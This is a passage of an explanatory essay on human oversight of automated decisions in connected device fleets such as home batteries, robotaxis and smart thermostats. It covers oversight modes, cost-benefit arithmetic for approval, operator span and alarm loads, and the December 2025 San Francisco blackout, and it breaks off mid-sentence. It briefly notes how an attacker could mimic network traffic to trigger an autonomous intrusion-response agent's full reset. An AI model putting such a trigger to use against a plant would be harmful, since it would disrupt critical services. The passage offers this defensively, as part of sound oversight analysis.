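# Human oversight and explainability of automated decisions in connected device fleets

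## Connected device fleets and how their decisions are automated

A connected device fleet is a large set of similar devices that one organisation monitors and commands over a network. Home batteries, car chargers, lifts, factory robots and driverless taxis now all operate in fleets. They belong to operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. Central software called the fleet controller determines what each device should do and sends it instructions. An operator on shift watches the fleet and can intervene, but the controller sends most instructions without anyone looking at them. Human oversight means the arrangements that give people some control over these instructions. Explainability means that people can find out why the controller issued a particular instruction.

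Home batteries are a simple example of a connected device fleet. A company might control 100,000 batteries in private houses, each able to deliver 5 kilowatts (kW), roughly the draw of two electric kettles. Together they can deliver 500 megawatts (MW), as much as a mid-sized power station. Real fleets have reached this size. The company's fleet controller charges and discharges the batteries, diagnoses their faults, updates their software and can disconnect any of them. The industry calls this arrangement a virtual power plant.

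California has several large fleets of connected home batteries. In a test on 29 July 2025, more than 100,000 batteries supplied an average of 535 MW for two hours, according to *100000 residential batteries in California tested as one distributed power plant* (pv magazine USA, 2025). *Sunrun and Tesla deliver record 580MW to California grid amid heatwave* (Bonner, 2026) reports that about 110,000 Tesla Powerwalls delivered 517 MW, or 4.7 kW each, during a heatwave on 9 September 2026. *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch* (Lambert, 2026) describes a larger event on 6 October, when some 85,000 Powerwall owners supplied over 600 MW. That is 7 kW per home, so many of those homes must have a second unit or a more powerful one.

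If all 100,000 batteries switched from full discharge to full charge, the grid would lose 500 MW of supply and gain 500 MW of demand. This 1,000 MW swing is large enough to matter to a whole country's grid. In *Kraken's Serverless Architecture for Keeping the Grid Green*, Bowman describes a loss of that size in Britain, where average demand is about 30,000 MW. One January morning, a cable from France tripped while carrying almost exactly 1,000 MW. The grid's frequency dropped dangerously low before batteries around the country went to full power and stopped the fall.

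### From sensor to actuator

A command begins with readings from sensors in the battery, which record its charge, temperature and voltage. A gateway, a small computer that connects the local equipment to the internet, passes the readings to the fleet controller, usually in a cloud data centre. In Tesla's fleets, each battery reports every few seconds, according to Tesla's *Virtual Power Plants Worldwide*. The controller combines the readings with prices, forecasts and requests from the grid operator to compute a set point, a target value for the device, such as discharging at 4 kW. It sends the set point back through the gateway to the inverter, the electronics that convert the battery's direct current into the grid's alternating current. The inverter is the actuator, the part that makes the physical change. The next readings show what the battery did. Bowman, an engineer at Kraken, the technology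 arm of the British energy group Octopus, warns that batteries do not always do what the controller told them to do.

Kraken's large battery sites use a more elaborate version of the same path. The cloud software sends each site a plan for the next 24 hours, and a pair of industrial computers in a cabinet on the site store it and carry it out. If the cloud connection fails, the site keeps following the stored plan, but nobody can change the plan until the connection returns. The cabinet also holds frequency meters. When the grid's frequency moves, the local computers change the battery's output within milliseconds, faster than a message could reach the cloud and return. Kraken words its commands as absolute values ("discharge at 50 MW" rather than "discharge 20 MW more"), so a repeated command has no additional effect. Electric cars have no such cabinet, and Kraken's instructions to them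 pass through interfaces run by the car manufacturers.

Even for a single battery, a decision can be made in more than one place. The cloud software writes the plan, the computer on site executes a copy that may be hours old, and a local rule may override both.

Engineers usually sort control equipment into a hierarchy of levels called the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, have listed the kinds of AI that are or could be used at each level. The table adds the battery fleet.

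| Level | What sits there | In the battery fleet | AI at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensors, inverter | Supplies data for predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The battery's own control board | Small predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Monitoring of one home or site | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble |
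| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Dispatch and maintenance planning for the fleet | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, trading, customer service | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

The model fits connected fleets only loosely, because it assumes that data move up one level at a time. Connected devices can reach the cloud directly or through a gateway, according to *IIoT Cybersecurity Explained*. A battery company's fleet controller does the work of levels 2 and 3 from a server that belongs among the office systems in the model. The loose fit also matters for security. According to SANS, a security training organisation, devices near the bottom of the stack have the most access to the physical process and the fewest built-in protections, so they depend on the levels above to shield them.

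### What the controller decides

Fleet decisions vary widely in their effects. A diagnosis is a claim about a device, such as that a battery has a failing cell, and has no physical effect by itself. Scheduling a repair commits money and a technician's time, and makes another household wait. A new set point changes what the device is doing now, and a later set point can reverse that change. A software update changes how the device responds to every later command. Disconnection takes the device out of service and removes the backup power that the household may have bought it for.

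It makes more sense to sort automated decisions by their effect than by the technical form of the command, since similar commands can have very different effects. CPSC's *Tesla Recalls Powerwall 2 AC Battery Power Systems* (2025) announced a US recall in November 2025 of about 10,500 batteries whose cells could overheat and catch fire. ESS News' *Tesla recalls 10,500 Powerwall 2 battery systems in US following safety incidents* (2025) reports that Tesla had by then emptied nearly all the affected American units remotely and that its technicians were dealing with the rest. Emptying a battery and keeping it empty takes much the same kind of instruction as selling its power on a hot evening, but it left the household without a working battery until a replacement arrived.

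### Rules, optimisers and learned models

The simplest way to automate a decision is with a fixed rule that triggers a given action when a reading crosses a threshold. Most local controllers use such rules, which can also trigger actions across a whole fleet. Bonner explains that one of the two California programmes behind the September 2026 dispatch starts when the day-ahead electricity price goes above $200 per megawatt-hour.

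An optimiser searches for the plan that best meets a stated goal within stated constraints. Kraken's optimiser takes in the prices its customers expect, the commitments they have already sold, the warranty's limit on daily charging cycles and any planned maintenance. It then works out what a battery should do, minute by minute, for the next 24 hours. It runs again whenever something changes, and every five minutes regardless. For electric cars, Kraken runs it twice. The first pass treats a few thousand cars as one big battery, and the second divides the resulting plan among individual cars, with each driver's request ("80% by 7 a.m.") taking priority over the fleet's needs.

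Predictive models learn from past data to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's demand or the chance that a part will fail within a month. They produce a number, which a rule, an optimiser or a person must then turn into an action. The agencies place these models at levels 0 to 3. Utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*).

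Reinforcement learning goes further, since the software learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results and acts on what it learns. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company, announced that several of its learning agents were directly controlling the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed in place. It reports that the unit uses 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) and that operators intervene manually less often. These are a vendor's initial figures from a single plant, and they provide little evidence of how well the method would work across thousands of separate homes.

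The newest candidates are language-model agents, which read instructions and documents in ordinary language, make a plan and call other software to carry it out. In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 publications, each describing a concrete system of this sort. Three quarters of the systems were in laboratory validation or demonstration, and only eight were in or near operational use. Their most common purpose was helping human users, with 71 mentions, compared with 23 for control and 10 for dispatching.

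That search ended in September 2025, the field moves quickly, and company practice may be ahead of published research. Later sources give mixed evidence. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) draws on language-model agents deployed at the Advanced Photon Source, an American X-ray laboratory, where their tasks include controlling the experimental stations. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026) still judges general-purpose agents insufficient for industrial uses that demand high reliability, partly because their outputs vary at random. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (2026) takes an intermediate approach, in which a language model helps shape the control policy beforehand but is never called while the policy runs the process. In robotics, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation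 Models for Industrial Control*, checked 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the best met only a fraction of them.

On this evidence, rules and optimisers probably still issue most of the commands that reach devices. Predictive models supply inputs to them, and language models are mostly used in human-facing tasks. Much of the difficulty of overseeing a fleet therefore has little to do with the latest AI. For example, an unmonitored optimiser can discharge 100,000 batteries at the wrong hour, just as an AI agent can.

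### In the loop, on the loop and in command

People can oversee an automated decision in several ways, which have confusingly similar names. With a human in the loop, the action does not happen until a person approves it. The battery company might require this for disconnections, so that when the controller flags a unit as a fire risk, the command to disconnect it stays in a queue until an operator releases it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. The evening discharge could work this way, with an operator who monitors the fleet's total output and can halt the event. A human in command sets the goals, limits and escalation rules but does not follow individual actions. For instance, this person might decide that no battery may fall below a 20% reserve and that any command to more than 5,000 homes must go to a manager.

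In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call the difference between having a human in the loop and on the loop crucial, because human approval is part of the decision only when the human is in the loop. A controller that announces an action and proceeds unless someone objects within thirty seconds has a human on the loop, however prominent the warning. They also describe a fourth mode, out of the loop, for actions too fast for anyone to supervise. Kraken's millisecond response to frequency is one such action. They reserve "in command" mainly for crises and disaster recovery, which seems too narrow for a fleet, where somebody also has to choose the reserve level and the price threshold on ordinary days.

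The distinctions go back to a ten-level scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in work on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level one the human does everything, and at level ten the computer acts and ignores the human. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The step from five to six is close to the modern step from human in the loop to human on the loop. Human in command is not a level on the scale, because the scale ranks ways of handling a single action, while a person in command sets the terms for thousands of actions.

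An organisation normally uses several of these modes at once, and the same decision can move between them. For example, disconnecting one suspect battery may wait for approval when few other requests are pending, but a confirmed fire hazard in thousands of units may leave no time to wait.

### What is different about a fleet

All of this also applies to a single machine. A fleet differs first in the number of decisions. If the battery company replanned every battery every five minutes, at Kraken's pace, its controller would produce 28.8 million plans a day. An operator who spent one second on each plan would need almost 28 hours to review a single round.

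The devices also share hardware, software and often a supplier, so what engineers learn from one failed battery helps them with the rest. For the same reason, one fault can disable or misdirect many devices together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A wrong threshold that would stop one machine in a factory reaches every home in the fleet that received the same version.

Distance makes oversight harder. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest that staff check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses. Someone standing beside a generator can do that, but an operator in a control room cannot smell smoke in a garage two hundred kilometres away. The operator can also command a battery only while it is online. Tesla's remote discharge reached only connected units, according to the recall notice reproduced in City of Phoenix (2025). Responsibility can be divided too.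 Bowman describes large battery sites where one company owns the battery, another leases it, another operates it and yet another runs the software that plans its daily operation.

Operators, engineers and auditors need different information about the same decision. An operator has seconds or minutes to decide whether to step in. An engineer who maintains the controller can spend a week on one bad command, but needs the exact inputs and software version that produced it. An auditor, who may come from a regulator, an insurer or the organisation itself, reviews the decision months later and has to rely on whatever the organisation stored. That may be very little. Wilden quotes an expert who said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why.

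It is easy to forget the person affected by an automated decision. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that senior leadership, technical experts, security teams and vendors should take part in governing AI in OT, but they do not list customers. Often the customer has no complaint. In Inside Climate News' *Virtual Power Plants Showed Up for Their Biggest Test Yet*, a Californian whose batteries took part in the July 2025 test said he saw and heard nothing different in his house and could tell it was happening only from a phone app. Tesla's customers can also set their own backup reserve and leave the programme whenever they like. But a household whose battery the controller has shut off because of a mistaken diagnosis has lost its backup power and has no way to check the diagnosis itself.

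## Which decisions should wait for a person

An organisation cannot have a person approve every command sent to its devices, so it has to choose which ones should wait. A kind of action should wait for approval if it can cause grave or irreversible harm, if the software that chooses it goes wrong in cases its builders did not prepare it for, if a person can recognise some of those cases, and if there is time to ask that person before the harm happens. If any of these conditions is not met, approval mostly adds delay, and the organisation needs some other protection.

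### Testing the argument

Whether a decision should wait for a person depends on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much of it would happen before someone noticed. Reversing a command does not always reverse its effects. An operator can reconnect a battery in seconds, but if a household spent the night without power for a breathing machine, reconnecting the battery does not undo the harm. Selling electricity at a bad price can't be undone either, but the harm is minor.

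The number of devices matters too, because a switch that is harmless in one battery can destabilise the grid when the whole fleet makes it. The organisation also has to count the total number of devices across separate commands. If only commands that reach more than 5,000 homes need approval, twenty commands to 5,000 different homes each can cover a fleet of 100,000 homes without approval.

This part of the argument leaves out the harm caused by waiting. For example, an overheating cell keeps overheating while the request to disconnect it sits in a queue.

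Reasonable evidence supports the claim that automation goes wrong in unfamiliar cases. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI systems handle uncertainty that past data can describe, but struggle with crises that fall outside it. In new conditions a system may fail to act, fall back on a rigid routine, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Railway signallers describe something similar in *Understanding Is Key*, a study of their trust in software that sets routes for trains. They all agreed that the software performs well in normal running, but strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption, when they have the most to do. These are opinions rather than measured error rates, but they come from people who use the software at work.

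An unfamiliar situation is therefore a reason to ask a person. For the battery company, this could be a new battery model, a new tariff or weather outside the range of the test data. The controller can detect some of these cases by comparing its current inputs with those its builders tested, but it will miss errors that look ordinary, such as a price feed that is wrong by a plausible amount.

It is less certain that a person would recognise the bad cases. Most of the signallers considered the software less competent than themselves, which is weak evidence that they can tell when it is wrong. A fleet operator may also see only the readings the controller used. If a broken sensor reports 90°C in a cool battery, an operator who sees only that reading will approve the mistaken disconnection. The operator needs other information, such as a second sensor, a phone call to the household or the knowledge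 that a technician is working on the unit.

Sharma and Pursiainen point out that people in a crisis also misjudge more, attend to less and tolerate less complexity because of stress. Operators can be slower or less accurate when they take over from failed automation than when they work without automation, according to *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. An unfamiliar case is therefore a reason to doubt the automated controller, but it is not enough to show that the operator will do better.

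The time available for a decision ranges from milliseconds for frequency response to days for most software updates. If a person is to decide, that time has to be long enough to find the right person, which may be the slowest step at night, let them understand the request and get their answer.

### When approval is worth its cost

A simple rule puts these considerations together. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who stops a share d of the wrong actions reduces it to p × (1 − d) × L, but the organisation pays c for the review and w for the delay. Approval pays when the reduction is larger than those costs:

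p × d × L > c + w

Severity and the number of devices raise L. Reversibility lowers L, because the loss then includes only the harm done before someone reverses the action. Novelty raises p and may also lower d. Time pressure raises w, and it lowers d if the reviewer has to rush.

In an example with invented but plausible figures, one wrong set point makes a battery discharge at 5 kW for five minutes when it should have stayed idle. That wastes about 0.42 kilowatt-hours, worth 12.5 cents at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. For an operator who costs $60 an hour, a ten-second check costs about 17 cents. If 1% of set points are wrong and the operator stops half of those, each check saves about 0.06 cents on average. Approval would cost more than it saved even if every set point were wrong and the operator caught them all.

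A software update to all 100,000 batteries is very different. Suppose a faulty update would disable every battery until a technician visits, at $200 per home. L is then $20 million. If 1% of updates have such a fault and reviewers catch 30% of those, approval saves an average of $60,000 per update. Having two engineers each spend two days on the review might cost $3,200, and delaying the improvements might cost another $2,000. Approval therefore saves more than ten times what it costs, and it would still save more than it costs if reviewers caught only 3% of the faulty updates.

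The answer changes if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using. If two days of delay cost $100,000, the same review costs more than it saves. A one-hour review might still be worthwhile. Even if it catches only 10% of faulty updates, it saves $20,000 on average and costs about $2,300 in wages and delay. In practice, it is often more useful to decide how long a review should take than whether to hold one.

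Reviewers also stop correct actions, an important drawback that the rule leaves out. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, accounts for it. The paper uses expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, and requires the miss and false alarm rates for each.

Ignoring an operator's wrong rejections can reverse the result. Suppose the controller flags a battery as a fire risk, and 10% of such flags are mistaken. A mistaken disconnection costs $200, and an operator would stop half of them, so requiring approval saves $10 per flag. A five-minute review costs $5. If a faulty battery has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a $500,000 fire in any five minutes, the delay adds 45 cents in expected fire damage, leaving a net saving of $4.55. But if the operator also wrongly rejects one in a hundred of the correct flags,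 and each of those batteries keeps running for a month, the expected fire damage from these rejections is about $39 per flag. On these figures, the company should disconnect the battery immediately and investigate afterwards. It can then call the household or send a technician, and require stronger evidence before reconnecting the unit.

The rule also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A household that joined a power-selling programme agreed to evening discharges, but not to losing its backup because of a bad diagnosis. Whether the people affected by an action agreed to it has to be a separate criterion that applies however much other people benefit.

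### The cyber agencies' advice

The most specific official advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published on 3 December by CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners, nine agencies from seven countries in all. The agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency. The safety reason is sound, since problems with an AI system that directly influences control can escalate before operators notice them. Latency seems a weaker reason. An AI system may well be too slow for a control task, but requiring a person to approve its output will make it slower.

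"Limit" is open to interpretation, and the agencies do not ask for a person at every step. For an AI system that only makes recommendations, they suggest putting its advice through the organisation's existing process for approving changes. Where AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest intervention points triggered by safety thresholds, the output of alternative sensors or a change of state. In the battery fleet, a command might pause because it would move more than 25 MW, because two temperature sensors disagree, or because a home has just switched to backup power. With rules like these, the operator has to review only a small number of commands. But like any threshold, they depend on someone foreseeing what will matter.

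The agencies are firmer about language models. They say these models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions (those that bear on physical harm) in OT environments, because the models can produce plausible but false information. Under this advice, a language model could draft a repair order or summarise a battery's fault history, but it should not decide whether an overheating battery is safe to keep running.

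The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, although the agencies say organisations may also apply it to other automation. A battery company should apply it to conventional optimisers too, because they can misdirect just as much of its fleet.

### Matching oversight to tasks

Sharma and Pursiainen go further than the agencies by assigning each mode of oversight to particular infrastructure tasks. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the battery fleet.

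| Oversight mode | Infrastructure tasks | Similar decision in the battery fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | Balancing loads in milliseconds, preventing cascading electrical failures | Responding to a sudden change in grid frequency |
| On the loop | Predictive maintenance, steady operation | Running the evening discharge, booking repairs |
| In the loop | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | Reconnecting thousands of batteries after a fault |
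| In command | Crisis management, disaster recovery | Choosing which homes keep a reserve in a long blackout |

They also sort decisions by sector. They default to approval in health care, where errors can kill. For transport, they recommend supervision in routine operation and approval or strategic command in emergencies. That works for slower emergency decisions, such as whether to move a driverless car after a crash, but it cannot work for decisions in the second before the crash.

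The scheme is a proposal that Sharma and Pursiainen built from research literature, standards and EU law and did not test on operators. Its main weakness is that a single task can include actions of very different sizes. The table puts predictive maintenance under supervision, but predictive maintenance includes both booking one visit and taking 10,000 batteries out of service. Sharma and Pursiainen partly allow for this by listing risk, the consequences of error and response time among the grounds for choosing a mode. The task is a good place to start, but the organisation still has to look at the individual action.

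### From approval to supervision

Many engineers see approval as temporary. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and energy. Nearly all of them treated human in the loop as the current default, and many expected a move to human on the loop. One consultant who works on autonomous underwater vehicles said that people "need to always be in the loop at the start" and that companies could gradually take them out of it as confidence grew. The interviews mostly concerned generative AI in software engineering, so they are better evidence of what engineers expect than of what would be safe in a device fleet.

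The expected-loss rule partly supports these engineers. As p falls, approval saves less, until it costs more than it saves. But it is hard to know when p is low enough. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, after n independent trials without an error, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. In the software update example, approval costs more than it saves when fewer than about one update in 1,150 is faulty. The company would need roughly 3,450 fault-free updates in a row, or nearly 290 years of monthly updates, to be 95% confident of that from experience alone.

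Set points are easier, because the controller produces thousands of them every minute and each error does little harm. Experience can therefore justify requiring less human approval for frequent, minor decisions long before it can for rare, serious ones. For updates, the company would do better to reduce L, for instance by trying each update on a few hundred homes first.

Experience with one version may also be a poor guide to the next. The same consultant told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who extended an underwater vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The engineers presumably had some confidence in the vehicle before the change, but they had no test results for its new abilities.

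### Approval in name only

Some systems assume approval when nobody answers, so a person can block an action but doesn't have to approve it (human on the loop). The time-out limits the harm from delay, but it also reduces the share of errors that the reviewer stops. If operators reach 40% of requests in time and stop half of the wrong actions among them, they stop only 20% of wrong actions overall. That share will be lower still when hundreds of requests arrive together, which is also when a fault is most likely to be affecting the whole fleet.

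For each kind of action, the organisation can choose what happens if nobody responds in time by asking whether acting wrongly or failing to act would be worse. A routine software update should stay on hold, because waiting does little harm. A battery with strong signs of an imminent fire should be switched off, because waiting could be dangerous.

Approving 10,000 actions with a single click is also doubtful, though it can be a proper review if all the actions depend on the same question. When a manufacturer recalls a battery model, for example, an engineer can check the recall notice and the list of serial numbers, then approve the disconnection of every unit on the list. But if the controller has made 10,000 separate diagnoses, reading them at one minute each would take 167 hours, so an operator who approves them all in an afternoon has not reviewed them.

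Sampling is a partial solution. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 diagnoses are wrong, so 200 households would lose the use of their batteries for no reason. A reviewer who checks 100 diagnoses at random has a 13% chance of seeing no error. With 300, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The reviewer can learn from the sample that the batch is bad and should be stopped, but someone still has to review the unsampled cases or give those households a quick way to object, because the sample doesn't identify the other wrong diagnoses.

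### Decisions that are too fast, or nearly

Frequency response happens too fast for a person to approve each action, but people can decide its terms in advance, such as the frequency at which batteries respond, the most power they may deliver and the reserve they must keep. This keeps a person in command and lets engineers test the settings properly beforehand. However, if a setting is wrong, the batteries will act on it before anyone can stop them, so this kind of automation depends heavily on limits built into the system.

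Cyberattacks are a harder case because there may be just enough time to ask a person. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) reports that most security guidelines for operational technology (OT) leave the response to an intrusion largely to people. Le and Stadler trained an agent to respond by itself on a replica of a small industrial network with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. The agent can do nothing, reset one computer, reset the control process for one tank, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and renews its credentials, but it can temporarily disrupt the plant.

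*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that never sees the attacker directly. It receives six counts of network traffic per interval and uses them to infer how far an intruder has got. The best version performed almost as well as one with a full view of the system, but it relied on a model of how the attacker behaves, which a real defender may not have. Le and Stadler did not study whether the method works on other networks or against other attacks, and they have not yet included operational safety among its constraints. The agent's inferences therefore deserve the least trust during an unfamiliar attack, when the plant most needs help.

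The criteria suggest treating the agent's resets differently. Resetting a supervisory computer may leave operators without a screen for a short time, while resetting a live process interrupts the physical work. In the researchers' model, an attacker has to discover, scan, break into and inspect a computer before tampering with a tank. That takes at least five steps, and the replica ran in periods of 30 seconds, so at least two and a half minutes would pass between the first step and the damage. Le and Stadler acknowledge that real attacks do not follow this timing. Still, a plant could let the agent reset single computers early on and use the time to ask an operator whether to reset a process or the whole system. If an attacker could learn to imitate the traffic that triggers a full reset, requiring approval would also prevent them from using the agent to shut down the plant.

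### The customer's right to override

The people affected by a decision may want a say in it. On a Tuesday in the summer of 2022, when outdoor temperatures had reached the nineties Fahrenheit (above 32°C), the American utility Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for hours. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes one customer whose thermostat was locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. Xcel blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

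These customers had joined a programme that let Xcel adjust their thermostats in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reports 22,190 participants in Colorado, out of 1.5 million Xcel customers there. Participants could normally opt out of any adjustment. Xcel's website warned that they might be unable to override one in a rare system emergency, but this had never happened before in the programme's six years. An Xcel vice-president told Denver7 that participation was voluntary and that customers had agreed to give up some control. The customer with the locked thermostat said he had no idea this could happen.

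Xcel had a better case than the complaints might suggest, because it had published the condition, it faced a real shortage, and a blackout would have hurt far more people than the programme's members. But overrides had worked for six years, so customers had learned to think they were in control, and a warning on a website is weak evidence that they understood the exception. Approval by an Xcel operator would not have resolved the complaint either, because the operator could judge whether the grid needed the power but could not agree to a hot house on behalf of the person living in it.

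Xcel Energy now tells prospective members that they can "opt out of any event, any time". Home battery owners may get a weaker promise. Tesla's terms for a utility programme let it charge or discharge a battery at any time and to any level, and it promises only to "make efforts to respect" the owner's backup reserve and choice to opt out.

There is a practical reason to give customers an override as well as a moral one. Households know things that operators don't, such as that someone is ill, a storm is coming or the garage smells of smoke. With a working override, 100,000 households can each watch one battery, which is closer attention than any team of operators could give. But overrides also make the company less certain how much power it can supply. If 10% of homes opt out of a 500 MW discharge, only 450 MW is left, so the company should promise the grid operator no more than it can expect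 to deliver. Opt-outs will probably be most common on the days when the grid most needs the power.

A household's power to override an automated decision should be strongest when the household bears most of the consequences, such as losing comfort or backup power, and weaker when they fall on other people. A family may accept the risk of fire to turn its recalled battery back on during a blackout, but a fire could also harm neighbours who have not agreed to that risk.

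## How many devices one person can supervise

The span of supervision is the number of devices that one person can look after properly. It differs from the staffing ratio, which is the number of devices divided by the number of people on duty. An organisation can calculate its staffing ratio from an inventory and a shift roster. The span depends on how often the devices need help, how long each request takes to answer and how long a device can safely wait, so it can shrink within minutes even if the staffing ratio stays the same.

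According to *Advice, not control* (2026), published by Alphabet's driverless taxi company Waymo, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, but agents are not assigned to particular cars and do not watch any car continuously. They answer requests from the cars' software and then return to a common pool. The 70 also include a specialist team that deals with collisions and the emergency services. Judging whether 70 agents are enough would require data on how often requests come in and how unevenly they are spread.

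### Fan-out

The robotics researchers Olsen and Goodrich introduced fan-out, an estimate of how many similar robots one person can operate at once, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Fan-out depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to deal with it.

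fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is ten. While the operator helps one robot, the other nine keep working, and by the time the operator has helped all ten, the first needs help again.

Measured values of fan-out, the number of devices one person can supervise, are often modest. Olsen and Wood developed a way to measure it in *Fan-out*, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots levelled off at about eight in a simulated search task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve robots. *FleetScape* (2026) timed pilots in a study of drone inspection and found that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Checking a take-off took around 5 seconds,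 flying a drone by hand took 38 seconds, and replanning its route took 51 seconds. Take-offs made up half of the interactions, so these times imply a fan-out of roughly nine to twelve. The similarity of these numbers is partly a coincidence, because fan-out depends on the task. For example, a home battery that needs a person for ten minutes once a year has a fan-out of more than 50,000.

Fan-out is an upper limit rather than a staffing target, because an operator at full fan-out has no free time. It also tends to overestimate how many robots one person can supervise, because operators who are unsure how long a robot can be left alone check on it sooner than they need to.

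*Reverse to Advance* (2026) reports that in its most demanding task, which involved a test tube, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of running. The formula gives a fan-out of more than 30. The paper estimates that ten such robots would take up 31% of one person's time, but it warns that the average does not limit how many robots need help at the same moment or how long they wait.

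The usual calculation assumes that the robots work largely independently. Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly limit their analysis to robots that perform independent tasks. To use fan-out for staffing, an organisation also has to assume that one device needing help does not make another more likely to need it. That is reasonable for worn-out parts but not for heatwaves, power cuts, network faults and bad software updates, which affect many devices together.

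### How many alarms an operator can handle

Control rooms in refineries, chemical plants and power stations have benchmarks for how many alarms one operator can handle. Under ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's alarm management standard, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, about two is the most an operator can manage, and more than ten is a flood. EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, sets a target of fewer than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and lists up to ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable.

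The battery company can easily exceed these limits even with a diagnostic model that seems very accurate. Suppose that 100 of its 100,000 batteries develop a fault each day, and that the model detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones. Each day it will raise 95 true alarms and 999 false ones (1% of 99,900 healthy batteries). Operators will therefore receive about 1,094 alarms a day, and fewer than one in eleven will be true.

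Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is 7.6 alarms every ten minutes. The company would need about four operators on duty at all times to limit each to two alarms per ten minutes, or eight to limit each to one. For a single operator to handle all the alarms at one per ten minutes, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%. Making the model more sensitive would barely help, since detecting every fault would add only five true alarms.

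A second test is more useful. If the company alerts an operator only when two independent tests agree, and both have the same error rates, false alarms fall from 999 a day to about 10. True alarms fall from 95 to 90, so the company misses five more faulty batteries a day. It would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and for fire risks it may not be. The tests must also be independent, because two models that use data from the same broken temperature sensor will often make the same mistake.

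### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the main outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes the car also requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for the answer before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). During a larger outage one Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

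In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions, adding to congestion on already disorderly streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. It resumed most of the service the next day.

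Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and together they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops rather than cars. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, which SFCTA puts at 63, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

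Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion or another stationary vehicle. The count therefore overstates how many cars were stuck waiting for an agent. Nobody outside the company and its regulator can tell by how much, because Waymo has not published how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

The city's evidence comes from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of its fire, police and emergency departments as well. The agency identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Three incidents affected the fire department:

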